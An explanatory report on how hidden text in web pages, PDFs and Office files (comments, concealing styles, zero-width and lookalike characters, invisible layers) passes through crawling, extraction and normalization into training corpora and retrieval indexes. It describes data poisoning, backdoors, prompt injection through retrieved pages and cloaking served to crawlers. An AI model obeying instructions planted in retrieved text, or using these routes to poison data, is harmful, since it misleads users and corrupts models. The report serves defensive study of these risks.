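# Hidden Text in Web-Scale Corpora as a Data Poisoning Channel

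## How does text that people never see get from a web page into a model?

Large language models learn mostly from text on the web. Software downloads billions of pages, removes the layout and keeps the words. Some of those words are hidden text, which software reads from a page or file but a person viewing it in the normal way does not see. For example, a programmer may have left a note in the page's code, or a style rule may keep a paragraph out of view. Much hidden text has an ordinary purpose. Security researchers care about it because anyone with a website can add more, and a model that learns from the added text, or looks it up while answering a question, may behave differently.

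Common Crawl, a nonprofit, is the best-known public source of web text. It has collected pages since 2008 and publishes a new crawl (an automated download of web pages) about once a month. Common Crawl reported that its November 2026 crawl contained 2.2 billion pages. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of this data.

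### One page, from server to corpus

Take the home page of an imaginary bakery. The file on its server contains these lines:

```
<!-- Ask Tom about the new opening hours -->
<h1>Mill Lane Bakery</h1>
<p>Fresh bread every morning.</p>
<p style="display:none">Closed on 25 December.</p>
```

This is HTML, the language of web pages. The tags in angle brackets label each piece of text, with `h1` marking a main heading and `p` a paragraph. The top line is a comment, a note for whoever edits the file next. The styling `display:none` keeps the last paragraph off the screen. Each December the baker deletes that styling and the notice appears.

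A browser turns such a file into a visible page by rendering it. It arranges the HTML into a tree of elements, fetches any stylesheets the file links to, and works out which style rules apply to each element. It also runs the page's JavaScript, small programs that can add or remove text. Then it draws whatever is still visible. A visitor to the bakery's page sees a heading and one sentence about bread.

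A crawler skips nearly all of this. CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, requests the page and saves the server's raw response in a WARC file. That response includes the comment, the December notice and the HTTP headers, which are lines of technical information that the server sends before the page. CCBot does not run JavaScript, according to the marketing site Relevant Audience's *Common Crawl published an AI visibility audit*, which summarizes a Common Crawl guide. The archive therefore lacks text that scripts would add to a page for visitors, but includes some text that visitors don't see.

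Researchers can only partly reconstruct from the archive which text was visible on a page. Common Crawl's *Measuring Web Accessibility from Crawl Archives* (2026) describes an attempt to check the colour contrast of popular sites' home pages from the archived HTML alone. Of 428 usable pages, 188 yielded no pair of text and background colours because their colours came from external stylesheets or scripts. Where a page set only one of the two colours, the audit defaulted to black text or a white background for the other, and so wrongly reported some text as white on white. The archive does hold linked stylesheets, but matching their rules to the right elements would mean rebuilding a large part of a browser.

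The next step is extraction, in which a program called an extractor turns HTML into plain text. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, explain that this is done because people want to deal with models in natural language and because HTML is full of navigation bars, hidden elements and styling that are of little use for training. Common Crawl publishes its own extracted text as WET files. The makers of some corpora use these files as they are, while others run a different extractor on the WARC files. Either way, extraction removes most of the data. In Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl, the compressed WARC files total 84.78 TiB and the compressed WET files total 5.84 TiB, or about 7% as much (*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026).

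Whether the December notice is in that 7% depends on the extractor's rules. If it is, it appears in the plain text as the line after the one about bread, with nothing to show that a browser would have hidden it. The later steps usually can't check this, because they work from the plain text and no longer have the page.

The next step is curation, which filters, deduplicates and scores documents to decide which ones enter a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters behind Dolma 3, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. Fixed rules remove pages from blocked addresses and documents that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A language classifier keeps documents that look like English, and a second classifier scores their quality. Rule-based filtering and deduplication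 cut Dolma 3's web pool from 252.6 billion extracted documents to 9.7 billion. But these filters mostly accept or reject whole documents, so a short hidden line tends to be kept or removed along with the visible text around it.

The text that survives becomes part of a pretraining corpus, the large body of text on which a language model is first trained. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) glosses as "roughly, chunks of words", and replaces each with a number. The model is then trained to predict each next token. It is trained the same way on "Closed on 25 December" as on "Fresh bread every morning", whether or not people could see them on the page.

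Hidden text can take a shorter route into a model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents when a user asks a question and uses them to answer it. Common Crawl lists web searches, databases and specialised knowledge bases as typical sources. A typical system extracts the text of each page, cuts it into passages and stores them in an index. When a user asks whether the bakery opens at Christmas, the system finds the passages that match best and gives them to the model with the question. Because no training takes place, hidden text can reach the model as soon as the system indexes the page, and deleting the passage from the index ends its influence. Undoing what a model learned in pretraining is much harder, and Graf and colleagues warn that it may mean training again from scratch.

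### Four kinds of hidden text

**Text that browsers never render** includes comments, metadata (such as the description a site supplies for search engines) and HTTP headers. *Navigating the WARC file format* (Merity, 2014) shows a harmless example from a 2013 crawl, in which a radio station's web server sent a header named "X-hacker" that invited readers to apply for a job at the software company Automattic. The invitation was meant for programmers who inspect headers, and an ordinary listener would never have seen it.

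**Text that styling conceals** is in the part of the page that browsers render, like the bakery's December notice. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) catalogued live pages that hid text by switching elements off, shrinking type to a pixel high or less, matching the letters to the background colour, or placing the text off-screen or underneath something else. To decide what a visitor would see, they loaded each page in an automated copy of Chrome, waited 30 seconds for scripts to finish, and inspected the element that held the text.

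Hidden text is hard to separate cleanly from ordinary text. One signal used to detect concealment was a contrast ratio below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that the web's accessibility guidelines set for normal-sized text. Ordinary sites often miss that minimum, and in Common Crawl's audit about four in ten colour pairings fell short. A contrast test alone would therefore flag many pale grey footers that their designers weren't trying to hide.

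**Invisible and lookalike characters** need no styling. Suppose the baker pastes in the word "sourdough" from another program, with a zero-width space in the middle. This is a valid character that takes up no room and allows a line break. A customer sees the nine-letter word, but software receives ten characters, so a plain search for "sourdough" fails. Lookalike characters have a similar effect. For example, the Cyrillic "a" looks the same as the Latin one but has a different code. Stripping out the HTML does not remove either kind of character because both are part of the text itself.

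**Converting a page to plain text** can create text that was never on the page in that form. Li and colleagues observed that Resiliparse, a widely used extractor, sometimes wrongly merges neighbouring columns of a table. If the bakery listed a loaf at 4 euros with 12 in stock, this error could leave "412" in the plain text.

The extreme case of hidden text is a page served only to crawlers, a practice called cloaking. CCBot gives its name with every request, partly so that site owners can block it, and a server can use that name to send it a different file from the one people get. The text might be in large black type, so rendering the archived copy would reveal nothing concealed. An investigator would have to fetch the page again as an ordinary visitor and compare the two versions. There is little evidence on how often this happens. Khodayari and colleagues describe cloaking-style defences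 that publishers might use against AI agents as recent and not yet widely adopted. webhosting.today's *the file nobody watches* (2026) notes that JFrog, a software security company, published a technique called "parallel-poisoned web" in August 2025, but publication doesn't show that anyone has used it in the wild.

### Poisoning, injection and accident

None of this is an attack unless someone places text in training or retrieval data to change a system's behaviour, which is called data poisoning. The text usually acts during training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers to predict the planted sentences better. The effect can persist long after the page has gone offline. One possible result is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A harmless example would be a model that answers in rhyme whenever a question contains a particular made-up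 word and behaves normally otherwise.

Prompt injection happens later, while the model is answering, when it treats text in retrieved material as an instruction. Khodayari and colleagues trace the weakness to many applications combining the developer's instructions and outside text into a single stretch of language, with no reliable way to keep the two separate. If the comment in the bakery's file asked for a summary in French, and the model wrote one in French for an English-speaking user, that would be prompt injection. A user whose question didn't retrieve the bakery's page would notice nothing.

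Timing does not separate every case. False opening hours planted in a retrieval index could also take effect when the model answers. The difference here is that the model treats the false hours as evidence about the bakery, but treats an injected instruction as something to carry out.

Accidental contamination differs from both in that nobody set out to influence a model. The merged table figure and the December notice are both accidents. But intent can be hard to judge from the text, even when the wording looks damning. When researchers at Google searched Common Crawl for prompt injections, many of the hits were research papers, teaching material and security articles about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues found 27,860 matches for suspicious phrases in their Common Crawl sample and, after review, confirmed fewer than half of them (12,075) as instructions to a machine.

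### What an outsider can and cannot control

An outsider has a lot of control at the start of the path and very little after that. The owner of a page decides everything the server sends, including comments, headers and styling, and can send crawlers a different file altogether. Someone using another person's site can usually only add text through a comment box. Graf and colleagues' threat model assumes this second kind of attacker, an ordinary web user who has no access to the developer's training code, data or model but can run the filtering tools that developers have made public.

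The crawler's operator chooses which pages to fetch. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, prioritizes addresses partly by harmonic centrality, a score that is higher for sites only a few links away from the rest of the web. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the dataset as a sample of the web that generally includes a random subset of a site. A site owner can keep CCBot out with two lines in robots.txt, the file that sets a site's rules for crawlers, but has no comparable way to make it visit. Paris (2026) points out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later filter can recover an address the crawler never fetched. Paris is concerned with good text that goes missing, but the same limit applies to planted text.

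The people who build the corpus control extraction and filtering, so Graf and colleagues treat the arrival of planted text in a training set as a matter of probability. That is surely right for Common Crawl, but not for every dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that avoid this uncertainty. Some image datasets consisted only of lists of web addresses, so anyone who bought an expired domain on the list could change what later users downloaded. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of one such dataset, LAION-400M. Wikipedia's snapshots copied articles in a predictable order, so a vandal could time an edit to land just before an article was copied. The expired-domain attack fails against a finished Common Crawl archive, because the archive stores the server's response itself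 and everyone who downloads it gets the same bytes.

Web-scale corpora are too large for people to read through and remove whatever looks planted. FineWeb, an open English corpus built from Common Crawl, contains more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). That is nearly 14 trillion words, at the common rule of thumb of three quarters of an English word per token. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, every day, would need about 317 years to finish. Developers have mostly accepted this. Carlini and colleagues explain that neural networks cope well with random errors in their data, and that noisy data can even help, so developers have favored quantity over careful selection. Planted text is not random error, however, and even the thousand readers would see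 only the extracted text, where the bakery's December notice looks like any other sentence.

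## Which hidden parts of a page survive conversion to plain text?

Whether the bakery's December notice reaches a corpus depends first on how the corpus's makers converted HTML to text. Most large open corpora built from Common Crawl used either Common Crawl's own WET conversion or one of three extractors (Resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText). All four methods read the HTML without rendering the page, so they can detect some hidden text from the code but can't check what a visitor would have seen.

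### How the four methods choose text

The WET conversion filters the least. When Smatanik (2016), in *WARC to WET transformation (HTML to plain text)*, asked Common Crawl's mailing list how it works, Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl linked to the code and warned that other tools extract cleaner text. In 2020 another user asked whether the conversion removes boilerplate, meaning the menus, footers and notices that surround a page's main text. The programmer Tom Morris answered that it doesn't: "It just strips HTML tags." An inline style, such as the `display:none` on the December notice, sits inside the tag, so stripping the tag removes the instruction to hide the notice but leaves its text.

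HTML comments should disappear in the same step, since parsers treat the whole comment as markup. Common Crawl puts meta tags and HTTP headers in separate metadata files, and the WET file holds only the plain text and a few details such as the page's address.

Resiliparse extracts text from the tree of elements that its parser builds from the HTML. Its manual, Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, describes two modes. The basic mode collects the text in the page's body but skips scripts, style blocks and a few other elements that are normally invisible. The main-content mode, which was used for DCLM, a widely used open corpus from 2024, also removes menus, sidebars, footers, some advertisements, and invisible elements "as far as they are possible to detect without rendering the page". The manual's sample page includes a form field of the "hidden" type, whose value appears in none of the printed results,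 even when the user asks for form fields. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* API documentation adds that the program leaves out HTML comments.

An older version of Trafilatura tries a list of patterns for the part of a page that usually holds the article and takes the first match. It then deletes every element that matches one of several discard lists, deletes blocks that consist mostly of links, and converts the rest. The current code works in much the same way. As Trafilatura converts a paragraph, it erases the paragraph's attributes, including any style, so a hidden paragraph that gets past the discard lists can no longer be distinguished from a visible one.

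The discard lists therefore determine what happens to the December notice, but the evidence on them is indirect. The documentation for a Rust rewrite of trafilatura (Docs.rs, *trafilatura 0.2.0*) describes a cleaning step that removes scripts, styles, hidden elements and boilerplate. A rewrite normally copies the original's rules, so the original trafilatura probably removes paragraphs with an obvious inline hiding style, though the rewrite could have added rules of its own.

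Trafilatura has fallbacks for pages where this search finds little text, by default fewer than 250 characters. One fallback targets paragraphs "and/or JSON metadata", according to Trafilatura's *Core functions*. JSON is a format for structured data, and many news sites put a copy of each article in a JSON block that is meant for search engines and never displayed by browsers. The copy normally matches the visible article, but the extractor can't verify this.

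The oldest of the three extractors, jusText, cuts a page into blocks and sorts them into main text and boilerplate. According to Li and colleagues, it uses the length of the block, the share of its text in links, and the frequency of stopwords, which are common words such as "the" and "of". None of these features depends on whether the text is visible, so a long hidden paragraph in ordinary English should pass. The notice "Closed on 25 December." has 22 characters, too few to judge by word counts. In Jan Pomikálek's original 2011 design, such short blocks take the label of the blocks around them, so jusText should keep the notice if it stands between two blocks of main text.

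The makers of open corpora have chosen differently among these methods, as Li and colleagues and, for Dolma 3, Graf and colleagues report:

| Method | Open corpora |
|---|---|
| WET files | C4, RedPajama, the first Dolma |
| trafilatura | RefinedWeb, FineWeb |
| Resiliparse | DCLM, Dolma 3 |
| jusText | Nemotron-CC |

Dolma appears twice because its makers switched extractors between versions, so two versions of a corpus with the same name can treat the same hidden paragraph differently. Teams that build private corpora often use ready-made software, so the default extractor matters. NVIDIA's Curator toolkit defaults to jusText and also offers Resiliparse and trafilatura, according to NVIDIA's *Common Crawl* guide.

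### One page, four results

Suppose the bakery has a second page, about its bread. The server sends this, starting with one of its HTTP headers:

```
X-Kitchen-Note: Oven serviced in May

<head>
  <meta name="description" content="A family bakery since 1962.">
  <link rel="stylesheet" href="bakery.css">
</head>
<body>
  <!-- Ask Tom about the new opening hours -->
  <p>Our sourdough rises for a full day before we bake it.</p>
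  <img src="loaf.jpg" alt="A round loaf on a wooden board">
  <p style="display:none">Closed on 25 December.</p>
  <p class="summer">In August we close at noon.</p>
  <p style="color:white">Rye bread on Fridays.</p>
</body>
```

A rule in the separate file `bakery.css` hides everything in the class "summer" until August. The line about rye bread is left over from an older design with a dark background, and nobody can read the line now that the background is white. The alt text describes the photograph for people who use screen readers, and browsers show it only if the image fails to load. An ordinary visitor sees a photograph and one sentence about sourdough.

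The table shows what each method should keep. "D" means documentation, published code or a published description of the method directly supports the entry, and "I" means the entry is inferred from how the method works. The Resiliparse column is for the main-content mode. The table assumes the real page has several more paragraphs about bread, because trafilatura and jusText might find no article on a page this short.

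| Part of the page | WET | Resiliparse | trafilatura | jusText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible paragraph | keeps (D) | keeps (D) | keeps (D) | keeps if it resembles prose (D) |
| HTML comment | drops (I) | drops (D) | drops (I) | drops (I) |
| Meta description | drops (D) | drops (D) | drops from main text (I) | drops (I) |
| Alt text | drops (I) | depends on a setting (D) | drops unless the user includes images (D) | drops (I) |
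| Paragraph with an inline hiding style | keeps (I) | drops (I) | drops (I) | same as visible text (I) |
| Paragraph hidden through the external stylesheet | keeps (I) | keeps (I) | keeps (I) | same as visible text (I) |
| White text on white | keeps (I) | keeps (I) | keeps (I) | same as visible text (I) |
| HTTP header | drops (D) | drops (D) | drops (D) | drops (I) |

Conversion to plain text mostly removes the text that programmers write for one another in comments and headers, but hidden paragraphs can survive. An extractor can catch a hidden paragraph when the clue is on the element itself. According to Docs.rs' *decruft 0.1.4*, the extractor decruft checks for inline styles that stop an element from displaying or make it fully transparent, for several HTML attributes, and for class names such as "hidden". The class-name check relies on a guess about what the site's stylesheet does with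 each name, so it would miss an element hidden through a class called "summer".

The only sign that the August line is hidden is in a separate file, the external stylesheet. A typical Common Crawl metadata record, reproduced in Skeptric's *Extracing Text, Metadata and Data from Common Crawl*, lists an external stylesheet only as a link. An extractor that receives only the HTML has no style rules to apply. Even when a site puts its rules in a style block on the page, Resiliparse skips the block when it collects text.

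White text survives conversion for another reason. Its colour is set in the tag, but to identify the text as hidden, the extractor would also have to determine the background, which may come from a parent element, a stylesheet or an image. Deleting all white text would remove many ordinary headings that are readable on dark backgrounds.

An element's HTML attributes can also mislead. Browsers normally keep an element with the `hidden` attribute, one of those decruft checks, off the screen, but Siteimprove's *Programmatically hidden* notes that another style rule can override it. The `aria-hidden` attribute is worse evidence, because it tells screen readers to skip an element but leaves it on the screen, as the University of Illinois' *Hiding Content Techniques* explains. In the Resiliparse manual's sample page, a heading contains a small link with this attribute. The basic mode prints the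 link's text, but the main-content mode leaves it out, quite possibly because of the attribute, even though sighted visitors would have seen it.

The Resiliparse documentation is inconsistent about alt text. The manual states that the extractor includes it by default and shows example output that contains it, but the technical reference lists the default as off. One of the two pages is presumably out of date. A corpus builder who wants to know whether a training set contains image descriptions has to check the Resiliparse version and settings used to extract it.

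### The same crawl can produce very different corpora

Developers have rarely considered hidden text when choosing an extractor. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced DCLM, compared WET files with text extracted by Resiliparse and trafilatura. The WET text was at least twice as long as the text from either extractor. Resiliparse ran about eight times faster than trafilatura, and DCLM's developers chose it for its speed. Nemotron-CC's developers preferred jusText to trafilatura because it yielded more tokens after filtering.

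The extra length of WET text shows how little the WET conversion removes, but it doesn't measure hidden text, because it includes visible menus and footers. Keeping the extra text also lowers models' test scores. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, trained small, one-billion-parameter models on text from each of the four methods and averaged their scores on standard tests. The WET model scored 40.57%, and the other three scored between 44.02% and 44.74%. Developers therefore have a good reason to stop using WET files, which will also remove some hidden text. Based on these scores, they have almost no reason to prefer one of the three extractors to another, although the three probably differ in the hidden text they let through.

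Models with similar test scores can be trained on very different pages. Li and colleagues used Resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText to re-extract the Common Crawl pages behind DCLM, then ran each version through DCLM's filters and deduplication. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, only 39% survived with more than one.

That figure is about whole pages after curation, so it doesn't mean the extractors disagree about 61% of the words. A small difference in extracted text can change a page's quality score. DCLM's quality classifier keeps only about the top 11% of the pages it scores, and many pages will be close to that cutoff. Deduplication also adds some randomness, because two runs may keep different copies of nearly the same page. Li and colleagues tested for this by combining the three sets and deduplicating again, which removed only 7–8% of the tokens, so duplicates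 explain at most a small part of the disagreement.

Some of the disagreement between extractors varies with how websites are designed. Among sites with at least 50 surviving pages, Li and colleagues found that a single extractor supplied at least 60% of the pages for 26.7% of sites and at least 80% for 7.6%. A hidden paragraph in a site's template could appear thousands of times in one corpus and hardly at all in another built from the same crawl.

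Li and colleagues recommend running several extractors and taking the union of the pages that survive. This gave up to 71% more tokens than DCLM's own method, or up to 58% more after the second deduplication, which is attractive to developers who are running short of good text. But when only one extraction of a page passes the filters, the union includes it, along with any hidden paragraph that another extractor would have removed. When several pass, the version is chosen either at random or by a fixed order that puts the longest texts first. Neither method is based on which version is closest to what a visitor saw.

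### Crawls that run a browser

The crawls discussed so far are static, meaning the crawler runs no scripts. Common Crawl uses a modified version of Apache Nutch, an open-source crawler, according to a crawl record in Hugging Face's *dclm 10B tokens*. A rendered crawl opens each page in a real browser, usually a headless one (without a window), and saves the page after its scripts have run.

Static crawls and crawls that run scripts miss different text. If a shop's page loads its prices by script, a static crawl won't contain them. But it may contain text that scripts would have removed, such as an expired offer that the page deletes on loading. It also receives messages meant for browsers without JavaScript, such as the Resiliparse manual's example, "Sorry, your browser doesn't support JavaScript!" Resiliparse skips these messages unless the user asks for them. Text from ordinary web users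 doesn't depend much on scripts. Graf and colleagues found that readers' comments were generally present in the static HTML.

Running a browser doesn't remove hidden text by itself. Trafilatura's *Troubleshooting* guide recommends opening script-heavy pages with a browser automation library and passing the resulting HTML to the extractor. That HTML still contains every paragraph the browser didn't display, so the extractor would still output the August line from the bakery's page. Using a browser may even increase the amount of hidden text, because scripts often add closed menus and pop-up messages that a static crawl would not collect.

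Checking each element in the browser while the page is still open helps. Khodayari and colleagues did this for the prompts they found, and their checks would catch all three of the bakery's unseen paragraphs. But at their 30 seconds per page, the 2.2 billion pages of a single Common Crawl release would take about 2,100 years of browser time, or a month on 25,000 browsers running in parallel. A corpus builder could wait less time on each page, but the checks would still take far more computation than reading HTML.

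DOM Distiller is an article extractor that originally ran inside a browser, where it checked for elements hidden from display and ignored them. According to *go domdistiller* on pkg.go.dev, the version rewritten in the Go language lacks these checks because they would need a headless browser and all of a page's stylesheets. The programmers who rewrote it called the checks a small part of the original method. That is probably right for finding articles, but the checks were what kept hidden text out of the output.

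Some browsers display text that a stylesheet is meant to hide. The pipeline for Nemotron-CC-Math, a corpus of mathematical web pages, extracts text with Lynx, a browser that shows pages as plain text in a terminal. Lynx lays out text well but doesn't apply modern stylesheets, so it would display the December notice with the rest of the page.

Even a full browser can only show which text is visible at one screen size and one moment. Many help pages list questions and reveal each answer when the reader clicks. When the page loads, the answers are as invisible as the December notice, so a strict visibility test would delete the most useful text on the page. A test that also clicked on page elements would recover the answers, but it would take even more computation and might press the wrong button.

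### Text that conversion creates

Conversion also produces text that no author wrote in that form, and tables are the best-documented source. Li and colleagues observed that jusText usually drops tables altogether. Trafilatura keeps them in a simple text format but sometimes loses the contents of cells. Resiliparse separates cells with spaces and sometimes runs neighbouring columns together, as in the bakery's "412".

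An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that merging a table's columns does less damage than leaving its numbers out. They trained seven-billion-parameter models on a mixture in which one fifth of the text came from pages with data tables, then asked the models questions about Wikipedia tables. The models scored 11.9 with Resiliparse's version of the pages, 3.7 with trafilatura's and 1.6 with jusText's. A model that had seen more text overall but no such pages scored 1.1. The extractors also differ in other ways, and Li and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of those differences explain the gap. Still, the results give developers a reason to accept a few merged columns.

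Trafilatura keeps some code from web pages but collapses its line breaks and removes its indentation. Python uses indentation to group lines, so an extracted Python program may no longer run. Software can also garble accented letters when it misidentifies a page's encoding, turning "café" into "cafÃ©". Nagel listed encoding detection among the known problems of WET files.

PDF files are harder to convert than HTML because a PDF mainly records where to draw letters on a page, so software has to work out the reading order. The best-known failure produced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which refers to no real technique and has turned up in more than 20 scientific papers. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two articles from the 1950s that were printed in two columns. Digitisation put "vegetative" from one column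 beside "electron" from the other. Confusion between the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning", which differ by a single dot, probably also helped spread the phrase, since scanning electron microscopy is a real technique.

The three researchers then gave language models passages from the original articles to complete. GPT-3 repeatedly produced the false phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The researchers concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-3's training data in full, so this is a well-supported guess. Researchers have rarely traced a conversion error from a page to a model's output, and a merged phrase that sounded more ordinary would probably have gone unnoticed.

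Scanned documents can contain a layer of invisible text. Scanning software often recognises the words in the picture of a page and adds them to the file in this layer, so that people can search and copy them. PDF has a drawing mode for this, in which letters have neither fill nor outline. *PhantomLint* (2025) explains that such text remains in the file and that a reader can select it. Suppose the bakery scans an old recipe that calls for 50 minutes in the oven, and the software misreads this as 30. A language model that receives the text layer gets 30, even though people see 50 in the picture.

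Hidden text in Office documents can also survive conversion. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes a test compliance report that contains a false certification claim in text that Word does not display. Two common extractors, markitdown and python-docx, output the claim as ordinary content. The paper also shows that extractors can omit visible text. A sample manual stated a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi in its footer, and extractors that read only the main body left the limit out. Extractors can also drop footnotes, text boxes and tracked insertions. A summary of such a manual could be dangerous because it lacks the pressure limit, even if it accurately reflects the text the model received.

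A related accident happens after extraction, when developers build the tokenizer. They derive its vocabulary from a sample of text, and strings that are frequent in the sample get their own tokens. If such a string rarely appears in the model's training data, the model never learns how to use its token. The standard example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user who posted very often in a forum where members count upwards together. Some versions of GPT-3 couldn't repeat the name when asked. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed a way to find such "glitch tokens" from a model's weights and found them in many models.

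### Accidents or openings for an attacker?

The merged table cells, the microscopy phrase and the Reddit name were all accidents, but an outsider might be able to cause such errors on purpose. Resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText are free to download and give the same output each time for the same page, version and settings, so a site owner can check in advance what text they will extract from a page. In principle, this includes pages that read harmlessly in a browser but differently after conversion.

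Merged columns would probably be a poor tool for poisoning. A page whose columns merge in Resiliparse may lose its table in jusText, and an outsider usually doesn't know which extractor a company uses for its private corpus. New releases also fix old errors. The effort would gain little, since a paragraph hidden through an external stylesheet probably already survives all four methods as complete, well-formed sentences. Glitch tokens offer even less control, because a string would have to appear many times in the tokenizer's sample but almost never in the training data, and the developers choose both.

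Invisible layers in PDF and Office files are a more realistic route for an attacker, because whoever makes the file controls the layer completely. *PhantomLint* cites findings that many academic papers already contain prompts for language models in white text, which even a careful reader of the printed page would miss. The extractor correctly reads content that is in the file but that the application doesn't display, as *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* points out for Office files. Better parsing alone won't fix this, because the extractor would need to record which text was visible, and plain text has no place to put that information.

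## What happens to invisible and lookalike characters on the way to the model?

Invisible and lookalike characters stay in the text when an extractor removes the HTML. A page's author can type a zero-width space directly or write it as an HTML code, and a parser turns both into the same character. The character then reaches the filters and then the tokenizer, unless the extractor or a later cleaning step has a rule against it.

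### The characters and their ordinary uses

Unicode, the standard behind nearly all text on the web, gives each character a number called a code point. Programmers write it in base 16 after "U+", so the Latin "a" is U+0061 and the Cyrillic "a" is U+0430. Five classes of characters matter here.

| Class | Code points | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | U+200B (space), U+200C (non-joiner), U+200D (joiner), U+2060 (word joiner), U+FEFF (byte order mark) | Controlling line breaks and the joining of letters, marking how a file is encoded |
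| Direction controls | U+061C, U+200E–U+200F, U+202A–U+202E, U+2066–U+2069 | Mixing Arabic or Hebrew with left-to-right text |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00–U+FE0F, U+E0100–U+E01EF | Choosing one form of the character before them |
| Tag characters | U+E0001, U+E0020–U+E007F | Some flag emoji |
| Lookalikes | Scattered across many alphabets, such as U+0430 | Ordinary letters of those alphabets |

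Writers of some languages need many of these characters. In Persian, a non-joiner keeps two letters from connecting, which can change the meaning of a word. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a spelling meaning "names of" without a non-joiner and "a letter" with one. In Sinhala, the name "Sri Lanka" looks wrong without its joiner. Thai and Khmer have no visible spaces between words, so writers can use zero-width spaces to show where a line may break. A program that deleted every zero-width character would misspell words in some languages and remove word boundaries in others.

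Emoji depend on the same characters. The emoji for a woman cook consists of a woman, a joiner and a frying pan, and without the joiner a reader sees a woman next to a frying pan. The variation selector U+FE0F marks a symbol for display in its colourful version. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a selector affects the character before it only if the pair appears in one of three official lists. A selector after an ordinary Latin letter normally changes nothing on screen.

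Tag characters have the narrowest use. Unicode's designers created them to label the language of a text, but later dropped that plan and reused most of them in emoji, where they spell the region code of a flag such as Scotland's. A run of tag characters anywhere else has no approved purpose, so a corpus builder could delete it with very little loss. Deleting joiners would do more damage, and the Unicode Consortium warns against filtering them blindly.

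Invisible characters also arrive by accident. The byte order mark belongs at the start of a file, but it can end up in the middle of a text when someone joins two files carelessly. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, notes that Boucher and Anderson used invisible direction controls to create vulnerabilities in source code that people reading the code couldn't see.

Whether a character is invisible depends partly on the software that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. Of these, 130 had no visible effect in any of the three, though according to the paper some may still show up in certain browsers or editors.

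### What normalization changes

Unicode normalization was designed to handle text that can be encoded in more than one way, not to remove invisible or lookalike characters. For example, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a combining accent, and a computer comparing the two codes would treat them as different. Normalization converts such variants to one agreed form.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) describes how software normalizes text. The software first replaces each character that has a decomposition mapping, an entry in Unicode's database listing what the character breaks down into. It then puts any combining accents into a fixed order. Of the four normalization forms, NFD and NFKD stop there, while NFC and NFKC go on to recombine letters and accents where a single character exists for the pair.

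The "K" in NFKC and NFKD stands for compatibility. NFC and NFD use only mappings between characters that should always look and behave alike. NFKC and NFKD add looser mappings, which replace full-width letters (the wide Latin letters found in East Asian text), superscripts, circled numbers and ligatures with plain equivalents.

Suppose the bakery's page spells "bread" with six characters, using a full-width "b", a zero-width space after the "b", and a Cyrillic "a". NFKC replaces the full-width "b" with its compatibility mapping, the ordinary "b". The zero-width space and the Cyrillic "a" have no mappings, so both stay. The result looks like "bread" but still has six characters.

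Unicode also marks many invisible characters as "default ignorable", meaning that software that doesn't support them should normally display nothing. An operation called NFKC_Casefold deletes these characters, applies compatibility mappings and converts capitals to lower case. It would reduce the bakery's word to five characters, but the "a" would still be Cyrillic.

To deal with the "a", software needs Unicode's table of confusable characters. It uses the table to convert a string to a "skeleton", and two strings with the same skeleton count as lookalikes. The software decomposes the string, removes default ignorable characters, replaces each remaining character with the standard representative of its lookalike group, and decomposes the result again. Text that runs from right to left needs some reordering first. The skeleton of the five characters left from the previous step is "bread" in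 Latin letters.

| Character | NFC | NFKC | NFKC_Casefold | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width "b" | keeps | replaces with "b" | replaces with "b" | replaces only if the table lists it |
| Zero-width space | keeps | keeps | deletes | deletes |
| Persian non-joiner | keeps | keeps | deletes | deletes |
| Direction control | keeps | keeps | deletes | deletes |
| Variation selector | keeps | keeps | deletes | deletes |
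| Tag character | keeps | keeps | deletes | deletes |
| Cyrillic "a" | keeps | keeps | keeps | replaces with Latin "a" |

The operations that remove more hidden characters also do more damage. NFKC turns a recipe's "1¼ teaspoons" into something that reads as "11/4 teaspoons", because it expands the single character "¼" into three. The Unicode Consortium says that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". Skeletons are worse for people or models to read. They replace the digit 1 with a lower-case "l", so "12 rolls" becomes "l2 rolls", and they turn genuine Russian words into a mix of Latin and Cyrillic letters. They are meant for comparison, and the Unicode Consortium says they are not meant for display.

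The lookalike table and NFKC map 31 characters differently, according to the developer paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, which puts the table's size at about 6,565 characters. One of the 31 is the long "s" of old printed books. The table maps it to "f", while NFKC maps it to "s", as paultendo explains in a later post, *confusable detection without nfkc*. A corpus builder with many scanned eighteenth-century books would get different words depending on which operation ran first.

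### How much space a hidden word takes

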